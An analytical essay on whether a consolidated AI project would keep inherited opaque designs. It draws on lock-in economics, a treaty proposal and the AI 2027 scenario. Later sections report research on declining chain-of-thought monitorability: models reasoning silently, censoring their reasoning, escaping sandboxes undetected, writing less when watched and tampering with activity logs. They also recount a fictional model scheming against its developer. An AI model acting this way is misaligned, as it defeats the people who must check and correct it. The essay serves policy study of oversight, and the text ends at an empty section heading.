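# Whether a Consolidated AI Project Would Keep the Opaque Designs It Inherits

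## What a consolidated AI project would inherit, and when past investment should matter

A consolidated AI project is a single state or international effort that replaces the competing developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence. None exists yet. If governments set one up, it would take over the models, staff, software, data and chips of today's laboratories. Almost all of these resources have been developed around deep learning, a method that uses examples to adjust the numbers in a large network until it performs well. The resulting systems are opaque designs, meaning that their behaviour comes from learned numbers that people cannot yet read as reasons or rules.

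Competition is one explanation for why opaque designs dominate. These designs work and improve with scale, and a firm that paused to build something easier to understand would lose ground to firms that didn't. If this is right, a project without competitors could change course. But the explanation may be wrong or incomplete, because the project would still have the same chips and employees, which might tie it to the inherited design as strongly as competition did.

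Public ownership of AI laboratories became a political issue in the United States during 2026. In March Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) might go better as a government project, though Futurism reported that he did not think such a project very likely on the current path. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares that would go into a public fund. Three days later President Trump said that the government might take stakes in firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes this odd alliance and the reaction to it. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that nationalisation would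 speed up a fusion of corporate and state power. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, had been telling other technology executives for six months that the state was going to nationalise their companies.

Opinion has remained divided. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) argues that the proposals are nothing new, because every revolution in information technology brings calls for central management in the name of safety or jobs. By October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) was comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not be allowed to hold.

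Most of this argument concerns ownership, which does not amount to consolidation. If a government held half the shares of five laboratories, the five would still compete with one another. The Reuters columnist Dolan observes in *Automatic for the people?* that it remains unclear how a government shareholder would use its influence. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies, but argues that nationalisation usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies and export controls, and so has already begun. If so, a merged project would probably come at the end of a gradual process, with its suppliers and working habits intact.

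### The inherited stock

A government would mainly want the trained models, and companies own the great majority of them. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that companies produced more than 90 per cent of the notable models it tracked for 2025. No state could assemble a comparable collection from its universities. A trained model is a file of numbers that costs a great deal to produce but little to copy. It cannot be converted into a different kind of system, though it can help to build one by writing code or generating training examples.

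Only a few thousand people develop the most advanced models, according to a study by Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) summarises. Most of what these people know is how to make one architecture, the transformer, larger and better. AI systems now do some of the work too. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development, up from 1 per cent in March, with people supervising only the general direction. A project that took over Anthropic's research department would therefore also inherit the opaque models that do part of its research.

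Some of the researchers most inclined to try another approach have already left the largest developers. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites *The Economist*'s count of 29 new research laboratories founded over two years, which have raised $23 billion between them. A merger of the largest developers alone would not include these researchers.

The software includes programs that spread one training run over tens of thousands of chips, low-level code that makes each chip run faster, and large suites of tests. Most of those tests measure the quality of a model's output, not whether anyone can follow how the model produced it. The chips are very good at multiplying big, dense grids of numbers, which transformers require. They suit some alternatives much less well. Sparse models, for example, in which most of the connections are zero, take extra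 computing to train. Data is probably the part least tied to a particular design, since text, code and human ratings of answers could serve many designs. The data would still have gaps, because the hospitals that Klosowski writes about have good reasons to keep patient records inside their own systems.

### How training makes a model opaque

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Within each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a second operation then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Each step depends on the network's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers that start out random.

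Training sets the weights. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20. The training program scores that guess by the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 1.61. It then calculates whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the score, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After this, "Paris" might get 0.21, for a score of 1.56. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. In later stages, the goal changes from predicting the next token to producing answers that a person or an automatic checker will mark highly, but the program still nudges the weights towards a better score.

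Nobody writes down how the network should represent Paris. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explains that a feature of ordinary software exists because a programmer put it there, whereas AI systems are, in the researcher Chris Olah's phrase, "grown more than they are built". The essay also explains why examining the network piece by piece does not help much. A few neurons (single units of the network) each stand for one recognisable thing, as early researchers hoped all of them would, but most respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap, which researchers call superposition. Training rewards good answers, which superposition helps to produce, but does not reward a tidy internal structure.

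### Three ways to follow what a system is doing

Readable reasoning is the easiest kind of legibility to get. Many current models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. A supervisor can read these steps and sometimes catch a bad plan. But the same uninterpreted weights produce both the steps and the answer, and training that rewards good answers does not force the written steps to match the computation that produced the answer.

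In after-the-fact interpretability, researchers study an existing model's weights to try to work out what it is computing. Amodei describes how they used sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, to separate overlapping concepts, and found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. They have also traced short chains of computation. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a concept for Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some of them with these tools. However, Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million is only about 3 per cent.

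An interpretable design lets people follow how a system's parts produce its output. Small examples, such as a decision tree that a bank clerk can check line by line, are old and common. Building one with anything like the ability of a large language model is difficult. Singh mentions an attempt by the start-up Conjecture, an architecture called Cognitive Emulation that is meant to limit what a system can do and make it reason in ways that people can understand and control.

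A consolidated project could use readable reasoning and after-the-fact interpretability while keeping everything it inherited, and both would make that inheritance more valuable. Only an interpretable design would require the project to give some of it up. A project could therefore make a sincere and well-funded effort to understand its systems without ever moving away from the opaque design. That might be the right policy if the tools for reading trained models improve fast enough. Amodei bets that these tools will reliably diagnose models' problems within five to ten years, but worries that AI may advance too quickly to leave that much time.

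### Rivalry between firms and rivalry between states

The claim being tested is that competition keeps developers on opaque designs by discouraging experiments. Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) model two online platforms that must each experiment to learn which of their options work. Users arrive one by one and choose a platform, and each platform learns only from the users who choose it. A platform that tries a doubtful option serves its current users worse, and if they leave for the other platform, it also loses the data that would have made the experiment worthwhile. AI laboratories differ somewhat because much of their research needs no customers, but they depend on revenue and investors in a similar way. According to Singh, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, made a similar argument that competition between developers could make it harder to put safety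 first.

Competition can also encourage safety work and new designs. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by the institute Forethought, says that competitors scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products where customers want them and can tell the difference. It adds that a single project might innovate less, and that teams inside it might keep racing each other. Amodei says Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries that must explain their decisions, such as mortgage lending. A competitive capital market also gave 29 new laboratories $23 billion. A government that closed that market would remove some of the pressure against unusual designs, but also much of their funding.

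A national project ends rivalry between firms in one country but not rivalry between states, which it may intensify. Forethought says that a merger of American developers could prompt China to merge its own or to try harder to steal the American models, but is unsure whether racing between the two countries would increase or decrease overall. In its analysis, the size of the lead matters most, because a country that is far ahead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken. Amodei similarly argues that with a lead of one or two years, the United States and its allies could use part of it to work on interpretability, but that if China drew level, any slowdown would become essentially impossible.

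An international project that included both China and the United States would be different, but it is a distant prospect. Robert Trager, who co-directs an institute for AI governance at Oxford, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the two countries on the pace of AI development. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, writes that each government appears to believe it must outdo the other to dominate militarily and economically. So if a merged American project kept opaque designs, that alone would not refute the claim about competition, because the project could still be competing with China.

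### Sunk costs and switching costs

Suppose the rivalry is over. A large past investment is not enough reason for the project to keep what it inherited, but it can matter to the decision. People tend to think either that so large an investment must not go to waste or, if they have heard of the sunk cost fallacy, that it is irrelevant. A small example shows why both views are mistaken.

Suppose a project has spent 100 on hardware. Finishing a system of the inherited design will cost 20 more, while building an interpretable system instead will cost 60 more. The 100 is a sunk cost, money that no present choice can recover, so it should play no part in the decision. The switching cost, the extra future cost of changing design instead of continuing, is 40. The project should switch if the gain in safety is worth more than that and continue if it is worth less.

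Past spending still affects the figures that count. Continuing costs only 20 because the project already owns suitable hardware. Past investment should matter only through its effect on what each option will cost and yield from now on. A project that keeps an inherited design is therefore not necessarily committing the sunk cost fallacy; that depends on its managers' reasons. It is reasonable to keep the design because the project has the chips and the other design would need new ones, but not because the project paid too much for the chips to leave them idle.

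The gap of 40 can also change. If other users would pay 15 for the old hardware, the net cost of switching is 45 and the gap shrinks to 25. It shrinks further if the interpretable system could run on half of the old chips. The gap can also grow, because each year of work on the inherited design makes the next year of that work cheaper without making the alternative cheaper.

Skills matter here in the same way as hardware, except that they cannot be sold. *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* (1994), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, models a single producer who gets better at a technology by using it. In the model, the benefits of practice on any one technology eventually run out, so output can keep growing only if the producer moves to better technologies from time to time. But expertise is partly specific to the technology, and some of it is lost in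 the move. An expert therefore has more to lose by switching than a beginner does, which is a problem for a project whose appeal is that it employs the world's leading experts. The AI systems that now do part of the research could make switching easier if they learn unfamiliar designs faster than people can, or harder if they are best at extending the methods that produced them.

Safety is the hardest quantity to estimate. A project's managers can get price quotes for chips, but not for being able to see why a system acts as it does. They therefore tend to give this benefit less weight than costs they can measure.

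### Lock-in when nobody is in charge

Economists' theory of how technologies persist after better ones become available starts from increasing returns, the tendency of some technologies to become more attractive as more people use them, because users and makers learn or complementary products appear. Alfred Marshall observed in 1890 that when several firms have increasing returns, the market goes to whichever gets a good start, and economists cannot predict from theory which firm that will be. In the 1980s, W. Brian Arthur addressed this problem by treating the growth of a market as a process subject to chance events, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*.

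The standard statement is Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*; an earlier version, Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, sets out the same machinery. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order and choose once. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A. The other half, the S-types, prefer B. The payoffs also depend on n_A and n_B, the numbers who have already chosen each technology:

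| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here a_R is larger than b_R, and b_S is larger than a_S. With increasing returns, r and s are positive. At first each type follows its own taste, and the lead of A over B wanders up and down like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. But an S-type will desert B as soon as

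n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s,

and from then on everybody chooses A, which only widens the lead. A similar threshold exists on the other side. The process must sooner or later cross one of the two, and it never comes back. That is lock-in: an early lead keeps a technology in use even if another would have served better.

A small early lead can substantially change a technology's chance of taking the market. If each type of adopter values its preferred technology by 4.5 more than the other, and each earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value, the market tips when either technology leads by five. From an even start, this takes 25 adopters on average, and each technology has an equal chance of winning. An accidental lead of just two raises A's chance of taking the entire market to 70 per cent. If each earlier adopter adds 2 instead, a lead of three is enough to tip the market, which takes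 nine adopters on average from an even start.

Two variations that Arthur discusses come closer to the position of a consolidated project. In one, all adopters have the same tastes. Say A is worth 10 to an adopter at first and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth 8 and would gain 0.5. The first adopter takes A, and so does every later one. After twenty adoptions A is worth 12, but B would have been worth 18 if people had chosen it from the beginning. No adopter has made an error, since each chose the technology that was worth more at the time. In the other variation, which Arthur regards as the most common in practice, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and when the conditions change, users and machinery have already adapted to it. Arthur's examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. The worry about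 AI is similarly that designs are adopted because they suit commercial rivalry, and that users and machinery will have adapted to them by the time the rivalry ends. Arthur adds that once the market has tipped, small subsidies to the excluded technology achieve nothing, and large ones may simply drive out the other.

The usual example of this outside the model is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 to stop an early typewriter's bars from jamming, and typists have used the layout ever since, although Arthur's working paper cites a report that a rival, the Dvorak keyboard of 1932, was 35 per cent faster. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix on the model, repeats the usual verdict that QWERTY and the VHS video recorder were both inferior technologies that won.

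In "The Fable of the Keys" (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence that the Dvorak keyboard was better and found it poor. August Dvorak had been involved in the tests that favoured his keyboard, and a government test in the 1950s had found no advantage in retraining typists. In "Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History" (1995), they made a more general objection. An old choice that persists may still be as good as any other, so its persistence alone is not evidence of a failure. A choice that looks bad only in hindsight is not a failure either, because nobody could have known better at the time. Lock-in does preventable harm only when people fail to switch to a known, available option whose advantage exceeds the cost of switching. Liebowitz and Margolis thought such cases rare, because when switching would create more value than it costs, somebody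 can make money by bringing it about. The owner of the better technology can rent it out cheaply, guarantee results, or pay the first users to convert.

This is a strong reply, and it is a reason to doubt any account in which an inferior design survives on habit alone. How well it applies here is uncertain, because an entrepreneur will move the market to a better design only if they can collect the gain, and much of the gain from a safer AI system would go to people who never bought it. A consolidated project would also leave no entrepreneurs. But its single decision-maker would take both the early loss and the later benefit, so it could choose B at 8 today to get 18 later. A merger would therefore solve the problem if the only problem were a lack of coordination.

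### Lock-in when one planner decides

The planner in that last example knew how fast each technology would improve. *Tortoises and Hares* (Cowan 1991) models a central authority that lacks this knowledge and chooses which technology to use in each period. Technologies improve with use, and the authority learns how good each one is only by using it, so every choice yields both output and information. Central control can raise the expected value of the whole sequence of choices, but one technology still ends up with the entire market, and it may not be the best one.

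Cowan's thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, goes further, showing that even an authority with complete control over every decision cannot guarantee that an inferior technology will lose. With increasing returns, the authority eventually knows that it will use only one technology from then on, which never happens without them. Cowan's simulations also suggest that stronger learning effects bring earlier lock-in and make the inferior technology more likely to win. The thesis uses the history of the light water nuclear reactor as an example. These results are discouraging for AI because learning effects in deep learning seem to be very strong.

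An example shows how a sensible planner gets into this position. The known design yields 10 a year. An untried design will yield 14 a year with probability 0.3, and otherwise 4. Its expected yield is 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 4 = 7, so a project that looked only one year ahead would never touch it. But one year of use reveals which of the two it is, and the project can go back to the known design if the news is bad. The trial year loses 3 on average. In each later year there is a 0.3 chance of being 4 better off, a gain of 1.2. Over N years in all, the trial is worth

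1.2 × (N − 1) − 3.

That comes to −0.6 for three years and +0.6 for four, so the trial is worthwhile only if the project expects to run for at least four years.

The threshold rises quickly under less favorable assumptions. If it takes two years to find out whether the new design works, the trial loses 6 and the project needs at least eight years. If the managers put the chance of success at 0.15 instead of 0.3, the project needs nine. They may well have grounds for such caution. Rasmusen (1992) cites a survey on investment proposals in which 80 per cent of respondents thought that revenue forecasts were overstated. Usually, only a new design's advocates can estimate its prospects, and everyone knows they favor it.

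A trial can also mislead. Suppose that even the good version of the new design has a one-in-four chance of early problems that cut its first-year yield to 4. The first trial now needs a horizon of six years to be worthwhile, so a project with ten years left will run it. If the result is bad, the chance that the design is good falls from 30 per cent to a little under 10. A second trial would then need fifteen years to be worthwhile, and the project has only nine, so it gives up. In 7.5 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.25), the project permanently abandons the better design, even though it makes the right decision on the information it has. Liebowitz and Margolis would not call this a failure, because nobody knew of a better option at the time, but the project would still be running the worse design.

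Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on the time available to recover its cost, which rivalry can shorten. A firm that may lose its customers within a year or two cannot count on having four years to recover that cost. A project that has absorbed its domestic competitors perhaps can, and to that extent the end of commercial rivalry would favour experiment. If a foreign competitor remains, however, the project may have only as long as its lead lasts. Amodei's hoped-for lead of one or two years would be too short for the trial in the example, though it might be long enough to improve the tools for reading existing models, which is how Amodei proposes to use it. A treaty that bound both countries could extend the time available to decades, if the governments funding the project expected the treaty to last.

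## Two published plans: a treaty organisation and the merger in AI 2027

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, has drafted a treaty that might give a consolidated project more time. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an organisation through which a group of mostly democratic countries would build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a story with two endings. In one, the US government merges the country's leading AI companies during a race with China, shortly after one of them has gone back to a model whose reasoning people can read.

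Neither text is mainly about legibility, but both are concrete enough to ask what the project would start from and who would choose the design. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. *AI 2027* is a scenario, so its events are not evidence. It is useful because it works through a merger month by month, and its order of events differs from what one would expect from the argument about competition.

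### A treaty organisation that hires existing companies

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, an international organisation that governments founded in the 1960s to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the usual precedents, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI will probably have more commercial than military or scientific uses.

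The founding members of "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make it more likely that China will join later. All members would ban frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models, outside the project.

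Votes would follow ownership, except that companies would get none. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and countries that keep to the rules without joining 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries and to companies. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States or any four founders together could block them.

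The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes which laboratory gets the development contract, what limits to place on the AI's written principles, and when to deploy a model or release its weights. The list does not include what kind of system to build, so that choice would fall to the contractor or to a simple majority, which means the United States. A system that nobody can read could still meet the treaty's definition of a "safe" model, which is one that people have tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of it and that cannot help anyone cause a catastrophe. Members who wanted a legible system could try to require one in the project's responsible scaling policy, which sets safety conditions for building stronger models, but a supermajority would have to agree.

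MacAskill proposes contracting development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This is quicker than assembling a laboratory from nothing, and it makes the plan easier for the companies to accept. But it also brings in a company's existing design along with its staff, because the company would win the contract for what it had already built and its researchers would propose extending the methods they know. The project would own the resulting models and could pass them to another contractor, but all three companies MacAskill names build transformers, so changing contractors would probably not change the design.

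The planned scale makes a change less likely still. The project would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen, to get decisively ahead of any competitor. MacAskill notes that on current trends the largest run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Managers about to spend that much will want a method whose results they can predict from smaller runs, and an untried design has no record of such predictions. MacAskill also suggests that governments commit to buying very large numbers of chips years ahead to help manufacturers expand. Unless the order specified otherwise, these would be chips of the present kind, so the project would have bought hardware to suit the old design before anyone had compared that design with a new one.

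The draft treaty leaves some room for other designs. It allows "one or more companies", so the members could give a small second contract to a laboratory with a different approach. It would also restrict outside training only above 10²⁷ operations, a threshold the organisation could change. *AI 2027* puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so an outside group could use fifty times as much computing as GPT-4 needed. That is enough for a serious test of an interpretable design. If the group then needed a larger run to show that the design worked, it would have to ask permission from an organisation whose own contractors build other designs.

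In exchange, the plan would give the project at least a temporary monopoly, so it could slow down while AI systems were rapidly improving their successors. MacAskill thinks that pauses of only a few months could be very valuable. Researchers could use that time to test a model, study its weights or retrain it so that its written reasoning was more informative. People working without AI could hardly develop a new architecture in a few months, but if AI systems made research 20 times faster, three months would produce five years of ordinary progress. That is longer than the four years that justified a trial in the earlier example of a planner. The project would then depend on opaque systems to design their own replacement, and it would need some way to check their work.

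MacAskill's last general aim is to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, and the treaty itself is interim. The members would settle permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came first. This protects their freedom to change the organisation, but they would already have built the AGI by then unless 2045 came first.

### The order of events in AI 2027

The scenario's leading developer is a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which wants to beat its domestic competitors and China. By March 2027, thousands of copies of its model Agent-2 are working as researchers. They help find a way for the next model, Agent-3, to reason without writing its thoughts down.

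A written chain of thought is informative because a standard transformer can pass a result from a late layer back to an early one only as part of a token it has written. The model must therefore write down some of any calculation that takes more consecutive steps than it has layers. Choosing one of 100,000 possible tokens conveys log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, roughly the size of one of the network's internal numbers. The model uses a list of thousands of such numbers to choose each token. If a developer fed that list directly back into the early layers, the model could pass itself more than 1,000 times as much information, in a form that people cannot read. *AI 2027* calls this "neuralese".

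AI 2027, published in April 2025, judged that no leading company was then using neuralese in its best models, because training with it wastes computing power. An ordinary transformer can learn from every token of a known text in parallel, whereas a model with neuralese has to process the tokens one after another. The scenario predicted that better techniques would make neuralese worthwhile by April 2027, and in it developers adopt this opaque reasoning because it makes the models better at their work.

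In October 2027 OpenBrain's safety researchers present evidence that a later model, Agent-4, is working against the company. A whistleblower leaks their memo, and the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain to oversee the company. DeepCent, the Chinese developer, is two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, under heavy public pressure and afraid of what Agent-4 might do.

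OpenBrain then quintuples its expertise in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, by bringing in several dozen outside researchers. The newcomers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them contradicting one another, and discover that the model had largely worked out how to read neural networks and was hiding the solution. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models. The enlarged team explores dozens of ideas but puts the most resources into readable reasoning. The new model has to think in English, and its training does not reward it for making those thoughts look good.

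The result, Safer-1, speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, so OpenBrain needs about 18 days instead of five to make a year's worth of ordinary progress. Safer-1 still has the wrong goals, because most of its training is unchanged, but people can generally follow what it is thinking and would notice any serious plotting.

The merger comes only now, to protect a lead that the change of model has put at risk. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the projects of the five next-largest American developers and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 per cent. In January 2028 the project completes Safer-2, which has a similar architecture and much better training. By February it has Safer-3, whose more advanced architecture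 resembles that of Agent-4. People can no longer read Safer-3's reasoning, so they rely on Safer-2 to read it for them.

| Date in the scenario | Event | American rivals | Can people read the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Agent-3 uses neuralese | Several | No |
| October 2027 | Committee votes to slow down; Safer-1 | Several | Yes |
| November 2027 | Merger | Absorbed | Yes |
| January 2028 | Safer-2 | Absorbed | Yes |
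| February 2028 | Safer-3 | Absorbed | No |

China remains a rival throughout.

### What the scenario implies about rivalry

In *AI 2027*, a company gives up hidden reasoning while it still has American competitors, and the merged project takes it up again after they have gone. If commercial rivalry kept developers on opaque reasoning, one would expect them to adopt readable reasoning after a merger, not before. At least in this scenario, domestic competition does not determine whether developers use opaque reasoning.

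Competition with China might be, since the project builds Safer-3 while DeepCent is close behind. In February the best American model speeds up research 200 times and the best Chinese model 150 times. A defender of the argument about competition could fairly say that the scenario never removes the most important rival. But China was also only two months behind in October, when the committee accepted a much slower model. By then, the evidence against Agent-4 had changed the committee's view of the danger. It had made the benefit of readable reasoning clear enough that six of the ten members chose the slower model, which they might not have done a month earlier.

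The return to an unreadable architecture is a step in OpenBrain's published alignment strategy, so it does not look like an emergency measure. The strategy uses readable models to learn how to train good goals, then has each trusted model supervise a more capable successor. A project that followed this strategy with no foreign competitor might spend years on Safer-2 instead of a month, but it would still end up with Safer-3, because the opaque architecture is more capable and a monopolist would want that too.

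The strategy's weakest point is the idea that Safer-2 can read Safer-3. Earlier in the same scenario, Agent-4's neuralese becomes as incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people. There is some reason to expect Safer-2 to do better, since the project has recovered Agent-4's work on reading networks, and Safer-2 has good goals, whereas Agent-3 mostly tried to look good. But the people in charge could no longer check the successor's thinking directly and would have to rely on Safer-2's account of it.

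The change in this episode is also small compared with everything the project owns. Safer-1 runs on the same chips and comes out of largely the same training, with older models doing much of the work, and its weights are as unreadable as before. OpenBrain gives up one recent addition to an opaque design but keeps the design itself, so the scenario offers little evidence about whether a project would give up far more to get an interpretable one.

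AI 2027 suggests how a merger could make up for the research speed lost by keeping reasoning readable. OpenBrain's computing power rises two and a half times. On the generous assumption that research speeds up in the same proportion, a factor of 20 would become 50, closing most of the gap to 70. In December the project has five times as much computing power as China, and it has lost its lead but soon regains a small one. A government that valued readable reasoning could use such an advantage to keep it. In the story, the President decides in February to use the advantage to win outright.

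AI 2027 does not recommend this return to opacity. Its authors first wrote the ending in which the race continues, because it seemed the most plausible to them, and then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. They prefer the choice to slow down but do not endorse many of the other choices.

### Whether readable reasoning can last

One objection to the slowdown ending is that Safer-1 could not exist. The essay *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* argues that models which reason in text will stop improving before they can outperform the best human programmers. It estimates that a text-reasoning model that good would need about 5,000 trillion tokens of training data, based on the length of the tasks that 2025 models could complete, whereas all the posts on Facebook contain perhaps 140 trillion. If so, the project would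 have to invent a new architecture for Safer-1, and nobody knows whether it would improve with scale.

This forecast has aged badly. It relied on a slowdown in the middle of 2025, when the best model could handle software tasks of a little over two hours. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, reports that models with written chains of thought now carry out research projects. The essay also describes a different threat to readable reasoning, which is that these models rely less on writing out their reasoning as they continue to improve.

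Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had warned that this might happen. They called the chance to read models' reasoning promising but fragile. They asked developers to consider how each training or design decision would affect it, and to publish measurements of how easily a monitor could follow each new model. About forty researchers from most of the leading laboratories, including Pachocki, signed the paper, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

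OpenAI did publish such measurements for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The Stack quotes the model's documentation as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models". Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper and by then a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the company's safety strategy relied on reading chains of thought, for which it had no good substitute.

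The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several developers' models. Its December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives the main figures. In one experiment, the researchers had models solve mathematics problems without writing any working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would take to solve it. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best earlier model.

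A separate test gave a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length of task the model can complete without written reasoning, at a 50% success rate, at 15 to 40 minutes, with an uncertainty range of eight minutes to an hour. This came years earlier than the same researchers had forecast using data up to April 2026, when they predicted seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

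In another of the institute's experiments, researchers told models to leave a specified subject out of their written reasoning. Recent models do this better than older ones, but they still find it hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The experiment shows that models can censor their reasoning when told to, but 凤凰网科技 says the report has no data on how often they do it unprompted.

Researchers tested monitors that watch only a model's actions by asking models to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of the total. The researchers tested a pre-release version without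 its safeguards. The monitor could not see the model's reasoning, so the result does not measure legibility. It does suggest that a project that lost readable reasoning could not rely on watching actions instead, at least for simple escapes. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated operations.

Models may also change what they write because they suspect someone is reading it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less when told that a monitor is present. Still, when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their reasoning revealed the attempt. AISI considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that takes long reasoning to plan, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

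Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and because developers have to train the messages, they can no longer keep the reasoning entirely free of training pressure. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. And initial training with more computing power makes them much more capable before they write anything.

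The last reason is a problem for both plans. MacAskill's project would fund runs 3 or 10 times larger than the companies would have made, and if Pachocki is right, the resulting models could do more without writing out their reasoning, even with no change of architecture and no competitor. OpenBrain's method would also work less well, because it assumes a developer can restore readable reasoning by removing neuralese and leaving the written thoughts alone. If a model could already solve a 40-minute problem silently, its written thoughts would cover less of what it could do. The project could start from a smaller model, but that model would be less capable, and the scenario's drop from 70 to 20 might then be too optimistic.

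Competition plays a clearer part in the dispute about Astra's architecture. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs a token through the same layers more than once before producing any output. According to Fortune (2026), Pachocki replied that monitoring may get harder for reasons unrelated to such changes. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that he also said the longest chain of consecutive calculations in OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability".

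That essay presents the figure as reassuring, with reservations. A looped transformer is less extreme than the neuralese of *AI 2027* because it passes no extra hidden state from one token to the next. Running 32 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 64 layers once. But even doubling the depth may matter. Experiments on openly available models suggested that 1.3 times as many layers are enough to double the length of task a model can complete without writing out its reasoning. At that rate, twice the depth would lengthen the tasks about sixfold, although reusing layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

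The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised the larger worry that a developer might be able to add loops easily whenever competitors got ahead. A merged project could promise not to do this, and the promise would be easier to keep without domestic competitors. It is unclear how strong the temptation would be. The research that the essay surveys has moved towards fewer loops as models have grown. A model with 3.5 billion weights used 32 on average, while one with 20 billion used two. If using many loops turns out not to be worthwhile, developers will avoid this form of opacity whether or not they are racing.

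### Parallel teams, slowed companies and a halt

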